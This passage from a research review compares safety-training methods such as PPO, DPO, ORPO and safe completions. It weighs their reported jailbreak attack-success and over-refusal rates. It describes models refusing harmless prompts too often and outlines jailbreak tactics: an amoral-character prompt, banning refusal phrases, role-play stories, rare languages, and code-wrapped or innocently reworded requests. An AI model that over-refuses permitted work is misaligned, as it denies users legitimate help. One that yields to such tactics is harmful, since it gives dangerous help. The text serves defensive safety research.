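Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, formalise the argument by proving that every model PPO can reach from a set of preference pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach some of the models that minimise it. Their example also has three answers. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, and the data rank the first above the second. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss. PPO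 can't produce this model, because PPO's optimal model never gives an answer that the reference model never gives.

The proof depends on the reference model giving the third answer zero probability. A language model normally assigns every possible text some probability, however small, and in that case at least one reward model that fits the pairs would lead PPO to the same bad result. That reward model would have to be very wrong, though. If the reference gave the third answer one time in a million, the reward model would have to score it about $15\beta$ above the preferred answer. For real models, then, the theorem suggests a difference of degree between PPO and DPO. PPO's drift penalty applies to whatever the model writes during training, while DPO compares the model with its reference only on answers in the pairs.

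Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, in which the preference data covered only some of the answers to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but the drift penalty kept PPO from moving towards them.

### A gap that better pairs nearly close

Xu and colleagues also ran the experiment with Llama 2. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, and then trained it with PPO or DPO on SafeRLHF, the set of comparisons used in the paper *Safe RLHF*. Each comparison has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers preferred the more helpful answer when both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. Two evaluation models not used in training scored the results. Helpfulness is measured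 relative to Beaver, a model released by the SafeRLHF team.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

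The extra SFT used safe answers from SafeRLHF itself, so the model's own answers came to resemble the ones in the pairs. DPO's safety then rose by 16 points. PPO's barely changed (99.5% to 99.6%), but it had hardly any room to improve. This fits the coverage argument, because pairs constrain a model more when they contain answers like its own.

Removing the pairs of two unsafe answers raised safety by a further 24 points. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one even when both are unsafe, so some of the original pairs were training the model to prefer one harmful answer to another. Removing the pairs of two safe answers as well left only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. That raised safety again, but helpfulness fell by more than 5 points, presumably because the model had learned what a good answer looks like from the removed pairs.

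In their main benchmark, Xu and colleagues report the filtered version of DPO, which gives 95.8% safe answers against PPO's 99.5%. The gap between the two algorithms is 44 points or 4 points, depending on which pairs DPO trains on and what the model was trained on just before. Iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own recent answers, closes the gap. It uses the same loss, so the loss can't explain DPO's lower safety. Iterative DPO's helpfulness stayed more than 4 points below PPO's, so some of its safety may come from refusing too much.

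(What counts as PPO also needs some care. On a set of programming problems, a basic version of PPO with small batches made a 34-billion-parameter model worse than SFT alone, with 18.0% of the introductory problems solved instead of 38.6%. Larger batches and two other adjustments raised this to 44.4%. On Anthropic's dialogue data the same adjustments hardly mattered, but a team that compared DPO with the basic version on code could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.)

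If bad pairs cause most of DPO's problems, DPO should do well with clean ones. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) incidentally tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They took a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on everyday instructions and trained it on a mixture of 9,686 ordinary comparisons and 10,796 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set related to the one Xu and colleagues used. From the safety data they took only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, the kind that remained after filtering in the Llama 2 experiment.

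The study compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad. It also tested best-of-16 sampling, which leaves the SFT model unchanged and uses PPO's reward model to pick the best of 16 answers. The table shows the share of harmful questions that each model answered harmfully at a low sampling temperature, where it mostly gives its most likely answers. The training data include examples from PKU-SafeRLHF but none from the other two sets.

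| | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

With clean pairs and no prior SFT on safe answers, DPO does better than PPO on two of the three test sets and slightly worse on the third. The coverage argument therefore doesn't imply that PPO must outperform DPO. A model trained with DPO can generalise from the pairs to answers that aren't in them, and here it evidently did.

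The four training algorithms produce harmful answers at rates within 6 points of each other on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose questions resemble the training data, but the range is 50 points on DataAdvisor. A team that tested only on PKU-SafeRLHF would have concluded that the choice of algorithm hardly matters for safety. Chang and colleagues found the opposite problem with WildJailbreak, where a test set close to the training data made the choice of data look decisive.

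The best-of-16 results show that a reward model isn't enough by itself. At a higher temperature, where the 16 answers differ more, the SFT model answered 91.3% of the DataAdvisor questions harmfully. If each try had an independent 8.7% chance of being safe, 16 tries would include at least one safe answer 77% of the time. But the answer the reward model scored highest was harmful for 73.9% of the questions. Either the safe answers were concentrated on a few questions or the reward model scored harmful answers above them. PPO used the same reward model and reduced the harmful rate to 2.0%, perhaps because training on questions the model sometimes refused also taught it to refuse questions it never had.

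The rankings of methods with similar scores may be unreliable. The learning rate was ten times higher for PPO ($10^{-5}$) than for DPO and KTO ($10^{-6}$). Some difference is normal, because a rate that suits one loss can ruin training with another, but Janiak and colleagues tuned only PPO's drift penalty, partly to avoid false refusals. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't include the variation between training runs. That variation could explain DPO's 5-point lead over PPO on BeaverTails, but not ORPO's deficit of nearly 50 points on DataAdvisor.

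A comparison between DPO and steering also depends on how clean the pairs are. Steering changes a model's internal activations while it writes, without changing its weights. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares three steering methods with DPO, using the same number of PKU-SafeRLHF examples for each, on three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then attacked the models with AIM, a jailbreak that asks the model to speak as an amoral character, and with a prompt that forbids the usual refusal phrases.

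The untouched models complied with 41.1% of the AIM prompts on average. DPO reduced this to 2.7%, and the best steering method, which the paper calls Flow, reduced it to 30.8%. On the other jailbreak, the compliance rate was 28.8% for the untouched models, 1.7% with DPO and 19.8% with Flow. DPO and Flow led to refusals of almost the same share of harmless prompts (27.7% and 28.1%), so DPO's advantage isn't just a greater readiness to refuse. Later fine-tuning on harmless data removed a good part of that advantage.

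A gap of 28 points at equal over-refusal is large, but it partly reflects which methods were compared. The other two steering methods hardly changed the models, and few developers would choose them over DPO for this purpose. The amount and quality of the data also mattered. On the smallest model, DPO improved steadily with more pairs and did better with filtered pairs than with the original ones. With small sets of carefully filtered pairs, Flow sometimes matched or beat DPO. A developer with a few hundred good examples could therefore see a different ranking from one with many thousands.

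### Data and algorithm side by side

Unlike the experiments above, a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues varied both the data set and the algorithm over a wide range. They started from TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had already gone through SFT, and trained it with DPO on 14 preference data sets. For five of those sets, they cut the larger ones to 60,908 comparisons and trained the same starting model separately with DPO and PPO. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the same pairs and sampled answers to the same prompts. This part of the experiment is a five-by-two factorial design without repeated runs.

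PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across all the benchmarks. On safety it led by 2.3 points, its largest lead apart from coding. But almost all of the safety lead comes from one data set, Chatbot Arena, which consists of votes by volunteers who chat with two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Training on Chatbot Arena gave a safety score of 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four data sets, the safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points, and DPO was slightly ahead on three.

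The data appear to affect safety much more than the algorithm does, again because of Chatbot Arena. Across the 14 data sets under DPO, safety scores ranged from 58.1 to 93.1, a difference of 35 points. Without Chatbot Arena's two editions, they ranged from 89.5 to 93.1, a difference of 3.6 points. TÜLU 2 scored 91.8 before any preference training, so most of the data sets changed its safety little. Ivison and colleagues suspect that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

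In the matched comparison, replacing the best data set with Chatbot Arena lowers safety by 26 points under DPO and 13 under PPO. Switching the algorithm changes safety by at most 12 points, so the data matter more here, though only barely under PPO. PPO roughly halves the drop, possibly because the PPO model learned less from Chatbot Arena. Its instruction-following score also rose slightly less, from 44.2 to 49.7, compared with 50.8 for DPO.

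Of the five data sets, the most relevant to red-team data is HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and red-team comparisons. On that set, DPO scored 93.4 for safety and PPO scored 92.8. The tests behind these scores are too easy to show whether the algorithm matters when the safety data are decent. The safety score combines ToxiGen, which checks for toxic statements about groups of people, with XSTest, which is best known as a test of over-refusal. Neither uses jailbreaks, and a starting score of 91.8 leaves little room for any algorithm to show an advantage. Probably for the same reason, increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the safety score on another data set by only 0.1 points.

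### Why ORPO does well in one experiment and badly in another

ORPO performed worst of the four training algorithms in the LLaMA-7B experiment, and it fell further behind the other three on unfamiliar questions. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the imitation term in its loss causes this. But *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that ORPO gave the best protection of the three methods tested.

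Nguyen and colleagues fully fine-tuned three base models with SFT, ORPO and what they call reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the example answers first explain why a request is safe or harmful. They tested each model on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, 420 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, mostly wrapped in jailbreaks, and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. The first two rows for each model are attack success rates.

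| | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B:** StrongREJECT | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Over-refusal | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| **Gemma-2-9B:** StrongREJECT | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Over-refusal | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| **Qwen3-8B:** StrongREJECT | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
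| Over-refusal | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

ORPO has the lowest attack success rate in all six comparisons, though its lead over SFT with reasoning is negligible for Qwen on StrongREJECT. For Gemma, the choice between the two methods is hard, because the one that prevents more attacks also causes more refusals of harmless prompts. Gemma trained with ORPO blocks nearly all WildJailbreak prompts but refuses almost a third of the harmless ones. When it is trained using SFT with reasoning, it refuses almost no harmless prompts, but more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts succeed.

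Small differences in over-refusal mean little here. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same ORPO-trained Gemma twice with identical settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. Noise of this size is too small to explain most of the gaps in attack success.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compare ORPO with different methods. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with two kinds of SFT, while the LLaMA-7B experiment also compared it with the stronger methods PPO, DPO and KTO. ORPO could well be better than SFT and worse than DPO, and it beat SFT on every test set in the LLaMA-7B experiment.

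Neither experiment gives a clean comparison between ORPO and SFT. The SFT model in the LLaMA-7B experiment had no safety training. Janiak and colleagues chose this to show what the safety comparisons add, but it means that ORPO's advantage over SFT reflects both new data and a new loss.

In the other experiment, the training data differed between methods, although Nguyen and colleagues describe them as fixed. Both kinds of SFT used the same prompts, 16,000 harmless ones from Alpaca and 4,000 from BeaverTails. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, which this collection doesn't have. Nguyen and colleagues therefore matched the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts with the original BeaverTails data, which gave them 11,179 prompts with preferred and rejected answers. They don't say whether these included any of the harmless Alpaca prompts, and their appendix on training lists only settings such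 as the learning rate and batch size.

All three methods made three passes over their data in batches of 128, which works out to roughly 470 updates for SFT and 260 for ORPO. If all of ORPO's prompts came from BeaverTails, it processed about 33,500 safety examples over the three passes, compared with 12,000 for SFT, and they made up all of its training data rather than a fifth, as in SFT. These differences could account for much of ORPO's lower attack success.

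It would not easily explain the over-refusal rates. A model trained only on safety data should refuse more harmless requests, as Anthropic's early models did, yet ORPO refused fewer than SFT on all three base models. Perhaps the rejected answers helped the models distinguish harmful requests from merely alarming ones, which would be an effect of preference training. Or perhaps the preferred answers in BeaverTails contained fewer flat refusals than the answers used for SFT, which would be an effect of the data.

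An inexpensive training run could largely settle this. ORPO's loss is the SFT loss on the preferred answers plus a weighted preference term, so setting the weight to zero leaves only SFT on those answers. Training a model this way on the same 11,179 prompts would show how much of ORPO's advantage comes from the preference term. Varying the weight in small steps would also test the suggestion that the imitation term causes ORPO's weakness on unfamiliar questions. If it does, the weakness should grow as the preference term shrinks.

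The two kinds of SFT use the same loss and differ only in the text of the answers, for which GPT-4o wrote the reasoning. This is a change of data, although the paper presents it as a change of training method. On Gemma, the change cut attack success on StrongREJECT from 31.0% to 7.9% and over-refusal from 36.0% to 0.8%.

Nguyen and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activations for 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, and took the difference between the two averages as each model's "refusal direction". In all three base models, the direction after SFT was closer to the one after ORPO than to the one after SFT with reasoning. They take this as evidence that the training objective shapes refusal, not only the data. But SFT and SFT with reasoning have the same objective, so they should have been the closest pair if the objective were the main influence. On this measure, adding reasoning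 to the answers changed the models more than adding a preference term did, even with a different set of prompts.

### How far the data can be the same

The methods need different inputs, but one set of preference pairs can supply nearly all of them. SFT can imitate the preferred answers, KTO can use each answer separately with a label, DPO and ORPO can use the pairs as they are, and PPO can use them to train its reward model. SFT ignores the rejected answers, but this is a fair part of the comparison because it is a property of the method.

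For PPO and DPO, "the same data" can mean the same human judgements, which is how Ivison and colleagues use it when they point out that the two algorithms had equal amounts of labelled data. It can't mean the same text, because PPO also trains on answers that the model writes during training. Nguyen and colleagues excluded such algorithms for this reason, which makes their comparison cleaner but leaves out the methods for which the coverage argument predicts the largest advantage.

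Even with the same human judgements, PPO can use more information than DPO, because its reward model is a second language model with its own pretraining. When a 70-billion-parameter reward model scores the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model, what the larger model learned about harm in pretraining can influence the result without any new human labels. A fair test would use a reward model of the same size and origin as the model being trained, or train DPO on pairs labelled by the larger model.

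Xu and colleagues' experiment with iterative DPO gives a rough idea of how much it helps to train on fresh answers from the model itself. After the extra SFT, DPO on the unfiltered SafeRLHF pairs reached 71.8% safe answers. When the model wrote its own answers and a reward model labelled them, one round of DPO reached 86.7%. A second round, with new answers from the updated model, reached 99.7%, and further rounds added almost nothing.

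The loss was the same throughout, so these 28 points come from the training pairs. The first 15 combine the effects of two changes, because the model's own answers replaced those in the data set at the same time as the reward model replaced the human labels. The other 13 come from a second set of pairs, which the team could collect only after the first round had changed the model. Someone who sees only the saved files would attribute all 28 points to the data, but a developer deciding how to use a set of human labels they have already paid for would credit the algorithm, since the second round uses compute but no new labels.

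## The same prompts with different answers and graders

A developer can change most of what a model learns from a set of red-team prompts without changing the prompts, either by rewriting the answers paired with them or by changing who grades the model's own answers. The loss function often stays the same, although papers usually present such a change as a new training method.

### From human graders to written rules

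*Constitutional AI* was partly a response to the evasive answers of Anthropic's earlier models. The researchers wrote a short list of principles and used no human labels about harm. In the supervised stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a red-team prompt, critiques its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model trains on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness.

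The supervised stage changes the answers, and the reinforcement-learning stage changes the feedback. The reinforcement learning works as it did with human labels, so an improvement over the earlier models is evidence about the effect of the data rather than the algorithm. The AI grader would not account for all of that improvement, because the model had already trained on better answers.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues used their separate human labels for helpfulness and harm to train two scoring models. One learns a reward $R$ from the helpfulness labels, and the other learns a cost $C$ from the harm labels, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. Leaving out the drift penalty, the objective is:

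$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le c$$

In practice, the model trains on $R - \lambda C$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit $c$ and falls while it is below. With a fixed $\lambda$, this would be ordinary PPO with a different reward. The method therefore changes both the feedback, by asking labellers two questions, and the algorithm, by adjusting $\lambda$ during training.

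The constraint applies to the average cost, so a model can satisfy it and still give a seriously harmful answer to an occasional jailbreak. For example, if $c$ is zero, three answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 3.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards replace most of the human judgement with a checklist. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves too much to the AI grader. They also had trouble with human graders. In one experiment, some annotators favoured answers that gave people considering self-harm a US hotline number, which doesn't help people outside the US.

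Their procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers write a policy that decides which requests deserve a brief refusal, which deserve a gentler one (as with self-harm), and which the model should answer.
2. They break the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it apologises, complies, or criticises the user.
3. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true.
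4. A linear formula turns these probabilities into a score. The researchers fit its weights on synthetic answers whose correct ranking follows from the policy.
5. PPO trains the model on the sum of this score and the score from a reward model that has learned only about helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is usually the probability that statement $i$ is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. The team labelled only 518 answers by hand, to refine the grader's instructions. But the grader has to be a capable model. On these answers, the smallest grader averaged 44% accuracy and the largest 94%.

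The main result combines safety and usefulness in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1, and a baseline trained with human safety feedback scored 91.7. A model with only helpfulness training scored 95.8, so by this measure the human safety data made the model worse. The measure counts a harmful answer and an unnecessary refusal equally, but few developers would weigh them equally for requests about weapons.

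An F1 score also limits how low either component can be. With a score of 97.1, safety and usefulness must both be at least 94.4%, so the rule-based model refused at most about 6% of the harmless prompts. Mu and colleagues describe the human-feedback baseline as comparably safe. If its safety was also at least 94.4%, then given its F1 score, it refused between 11% and 15% of the harmless prompts.

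Both models were trained with PPO, so this gap comes from the feedback. But the AI grader also had a detailed checklist that the human graders lacked, and its scores went directly into PPO instead of through a reward model. Human graders with the same checklist might have avoided some of the over-refusal.

### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

Later work moved from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) notes. OpenAI's version of this approach, which it used for GPT-5, has the advantage of a controlled comparison. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusal training teaches a model to judge what the user seems to want, which leaves it open to anyone who can sound innocent. When OpenAI's o3 model was asked for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics in two ways, it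 refused the more suspicious wording and fully answered the other.

In the SFT stage of the new procedure, a reasoning model receives each prompt with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. An automatic judge discards unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. OpenAI's earlier refusal training worked similarly, but its example answers either complied or refused. The new examples can also give general guidance without operational detail, and their refusals include a reason and an alternative.

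In the reinforcement-learning stage, one grader gives each answer a safety score $s$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A seriously harmful answer gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets very little, because it is safe but useless. A safe answer that offers general guidance might score $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.5. Unlike the constraint in *Safe RLHF*, the product applies to each answer separately, so safe answers elsewhere can't make up for a harmful one. But it still allows mild violations. A more detailed answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.6$ would get a reward of 0.6, so training would favor it over the fully safe one.

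Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data the same. They tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Under an automatic grader, safe completions improved safety when the user's intent was unclear and made little difference when it was plainly harmless or plainly malicious. On malicious requests about illicit activity, safety got slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably mild, as one would expect if the product reward tolerates mild violations.

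Human reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30% of the time, with ties making up the rest.

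The gain in helpfulness is much better established than the gain in safety. The published standard errors for the 3-point safety difference don't include variation between training runs, and in the small models that Chang and colleagues tested, reordering the safety examples alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless prompts, which would measure over-refusal directly. The automatic grader's helpfulness scores on those prompts improved slightly, but they include only answers it had graded as safe. The largest improvement in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. Part of it comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with useful alternatives a higher one.

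The comparison keeps the general recipe fixed but changes both the example answers and the reward. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour so that the test is whether an answer would materially help someone do harm, rather than whether the user was seeking advice about wrongdoing. Training another model on the new example answers with the old refusal reward would show how much of the gain comes from the answers. Since the prompts came from ordinary use, the experiment can't show whether the model resists deliberate jailbreaks any better.

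### Whose answers the model learns from

Even when developers agree on what a good answer looks like, safety training can backfire badly if they take the answers from the best model available. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each model with SFT on a mixture of general and safety data, then with DPO on pairs of answers to the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF. Only the answers and the way of choosing between them varied.

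The table's columns for the three families show the share of 100 harmful requests that a model answered in the most harmful way, as judged by GPT-4o. The last column averages all six models under a cruder test, which counts an answer as harmful if it contains none of the usual refusal phrases.

| Preferred and rejected answers | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Keyword test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer; model's own answer | 57.5% | 43.5% | 68.5% | 86% |
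| GPT-4o's answer; model's own answer | 54.5% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 77% |
| Larger model's answer; model's own answer | 48.5% | 47.5% | 68.5% | 85% |
| Best and worst from the six models | 32.5% | 10.0% | 42.5% | 63% |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 27.5% | 4.5% | 34.5% | 36% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 24.5% | 14.5% | 38.0% | 74% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 13.0% | 2.0% | 28.0% | 54% |

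A reward model chose the answers in the rows that mention "best" and "worst". The eleven models are the six in training, four larger ones and GPT-4o.

GPT-4o rated all six models safest when both answers in each pair were the model's own. On the keyword test, the pairs from eleven models did better for five of the six and tied for the other. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more accurate, because a model can decline without using a stock phrase, as when one trained on its own answers replied that the request was "not appropriate for this platform". But in those ratings, a model's own answers beat the eleven-model pool by only 2 or 3 points for three of the models, too little to mean much with 100 prompts. Wang and colleagues also used plain requests without jailbreaks and did not test over-refusal.

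There is much firmer evidence that pairing someone else's answer with the model's own makes DPO less safe. The first row uses the same human-preferred answers as the original pairs but replaces the rejected answers with the model's own, which raised the average attack success rate from 26% to 57%.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns to recognise who wrote an answer instead of which answer is safer. When GPT-4o wrote all the preferred answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could tell preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly. When the model wrote both the preferred and rejected answers itself, the loss fell slowly and the classifier made more mistakes.

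The DPO loss makes this plausible, because a pair loses influence as the margin $m$ by which the model ranks it correctly grows:

$$\text{influence} \propto \sigma(-m)$$

At the start, $m$ is 0 and the factor is 0.5. If the model reaches a margin of 5 by imitating GPT-4o's style, the factor falls to 0.007, so anything the model could still learn about safety from the pair has about 1% of its original influence. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 5 requires the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one to grow by a factor of $e^{50}$, but that is a small change per word when spread over a 200-word answer.

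The researchers couldn't identify the features that reveal an answer's author. They repeated the training with the human-preferred answers, making one change each time. Attack success on the model in this test, originally 51%, was 49% after they matched the two sides for length, 60% after they cleaned up the formatting, and 53% after they matched how relevant the answers were.

Wrong labels might also explain part of the result. Some of SafeRLHF's preferred answers are unsafe, because the set includes pairs of two unsafe answers. After 50,000 safety examples in SFT, the model's own answer may sometimes be safer than the preferred one, and DPO would then train the model toward the less safe answer. Such errors are less likely with GPT-4o's answers, yet training with those did nearly as badly. The paper describes a variant in which a reward model picks the preferred answer. Its results would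 help separate the two explanations, but the paper's table of safety results doesn't include them.

Adding GPT-4o and the four larger models to the pool of six reduced the average attack success rate from 28% to 22%, so other models' answers aren't harmful in themselves. The harm seems to arise when the preferred answers consistently come from different models than the rejected ones.

### Does the rejected answer matter?

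The results in *More is Less* seem to conflict with Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), who conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the preferred answer matters most and the rejected one much less. They derive the model that minimises the DPO loss when the preferred answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from a distribution $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

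Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful prompt half the time, and 90% of the preferred answers are refusals. If half of the rejected answers are refusals too, the odds of refusing rise by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$. If only 10% of them are, the factor is $81^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model refuses practically always in both cases. Once the preferred and rejected answers differ enough, making the rejected answers worse has little effect on the optimal model.

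Pan and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt by quality. They averaged each result over three seeds. When the worst answer was always rejected, replacing a poor preferred answer with the best one raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best answer was always preferred, changing the rejected answer from the worst to the second best lowered the score only to 33.6.

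None of their tests measures refusals or jailbreaks, so applying the result to safety takes an extra step. The formula describes the model that DPO would reach with perfect optimisation, not what a real model learns during training. Once a model has learned to tell the two authors apart, it can't reduce the loss much further, even if it has learned little about harm. Pan and colleagues varied the quality of rejected answers, whereas the swap in *More is Less* also changed who wrote them. A developer can probably worry less about finding especially bad answers to reject, but should still make sure that the model can't identify them by style.

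Pan and colleagues also show theoretically that DPO and SFT can be nearly equivalent. If the preferred answers stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ is approximately SFT on the preferred answers plus a drift penalty. In their experiment, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and SFT on the same preferred answers scored 35.8. For helpfulness at least, most of what the model learned came from the preferred answers, which SFT can also use.

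### Reasoned refusals and a weighted loss

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) change the answers and then the loss in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, and they report enough intermediate results to separate their effects. They hypothesise that ordinary safety training teaches models to recognise harmful requests by superficial features. When they disabled the parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat most important for reasoning, its accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 41% to 24%, but its safety rate stayed at nearly 100%. Most of the harmful prompts were undisguised, so this shows that a model can refuse plain requests without much reasoning, which is weaker than the hypothesis.

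To change the answers, the researchers had GPT-4o write a line of reasoning for each of 16,000 everyday examples and 4,000 safety examples. The model learned to write its reasoning before its answer, as in the reasoning-augmented SFT that Nguyen and colleagues tested. It then wrote five answers to each prompt in a set of jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of the reasoning, the final answer and the two together, and the combined scores determined which answers to prefer.

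The new loss treats the two parts of an answer separately:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{reasoning}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + w_{\text{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ is a DPO loss on either the reasoning or the final answer, and its weight reflects how much the preferred and rejected texts differ in harmfulness in that part. If the reasoning differs by 0.2 and the final answer by 0.8, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The weighting is meant to correct cases in which sound reasoning precedes a harmful answer, or the reverse, which made up about 15% of the reasoning model's failures.

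These are the average attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, over the plain requests and 20 ways of disguising them:

| Training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| SFT with plain refusals | 9.22% |
| SFT with reasoned refusals | 5.42% |
| Reasoned SFT, then standard DPO | 1.83% |
| Reasoned SFT, then weighted DPO on the same pairs | 0.81% |
| Plain SFT, then standard DPO on BeaverTails pairs | 1.00% |

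Adding reasoning to the same prompts removes 3.8 points, and this step changes only the data. Standard DPO removes another 3.6 points, but it adds new prompts, the model's own answers and a preference loss all at once. The weighted loss removes the last 1.0 point. About 80% of that point comes from the four attacks that encode or encrypt the request, and most of it may come from just one of them, because standard DPO's results on those four varied widely. On all the other prompts, the weighted loss lowers the average only from 1.24% to 0.98%.

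The learning rate mattered much more than the weighting. On Llama-3.2-3B, attack success with the weighted loss ranged from 0.58% to 7.57% depending on the learning rate alone. The weights are also rather noisy. When Hu and colleagues reworded the instructions to GPT-4o, its new scores for the reasoning correlated at only 0.58 with the old ones, compared with 0.91 for the final answers.

The last row of the table weakens the case for the hypothesis about reasoning, because ordinary DPO on existing pairs, with no reasoning, did almost as well as the full method on this model. Reasoning seems more useful on Llama-2-7B, where ordinary DPO left attack success at 9.1% and the full method reached 3.4%, mostly because ordinary DPO often failed on requests in other languages. Neither result includes an over-refusal rate, even though the jailbreak pairs contained only harmful prompts.

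Hu and colleagues also trained other models on the pairs that Llama-2-7B had written. The attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.69% with these pairs and 0.81% with its own answers. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 3.05% and 0.91%. Both models did better with their own answers, but the borrowed ones still worked well. Llama-2-7B had written both answers in every borrowed pair, so authorship did not indicate which answer to prefer.

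## How broad the red-team data are

A developer can also change the prompts themselves, usually by collecting a wider range of them. Red-team prompts can vary in the kinds of harm they cover, from fraud to biological weapons, and in wording, so that similar requests appear in very different vocabulary. They can also vary in attack tactics, such as role-play, translation into a rare language or hiding a request in computer code.

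Each kind of breadth could help because a model may learn to refuse requests based on surface features of the attacks in its training data. If every jailbreak in the data is a story, like the one about the retired chemist and his grandson, the model can fit the data by refusing any request that involves a story. It may then give the same recipe to someone who asks for it as a Python function, and refuse a parent who wants a bedtime story. Adding other tactics makes this shortcut fit the data less well. Similarly, a model trained only on attacks that call explosives "bombs" may miss a request that uses a technical name, and one trained to refuse only violent requests may still help with fraud.

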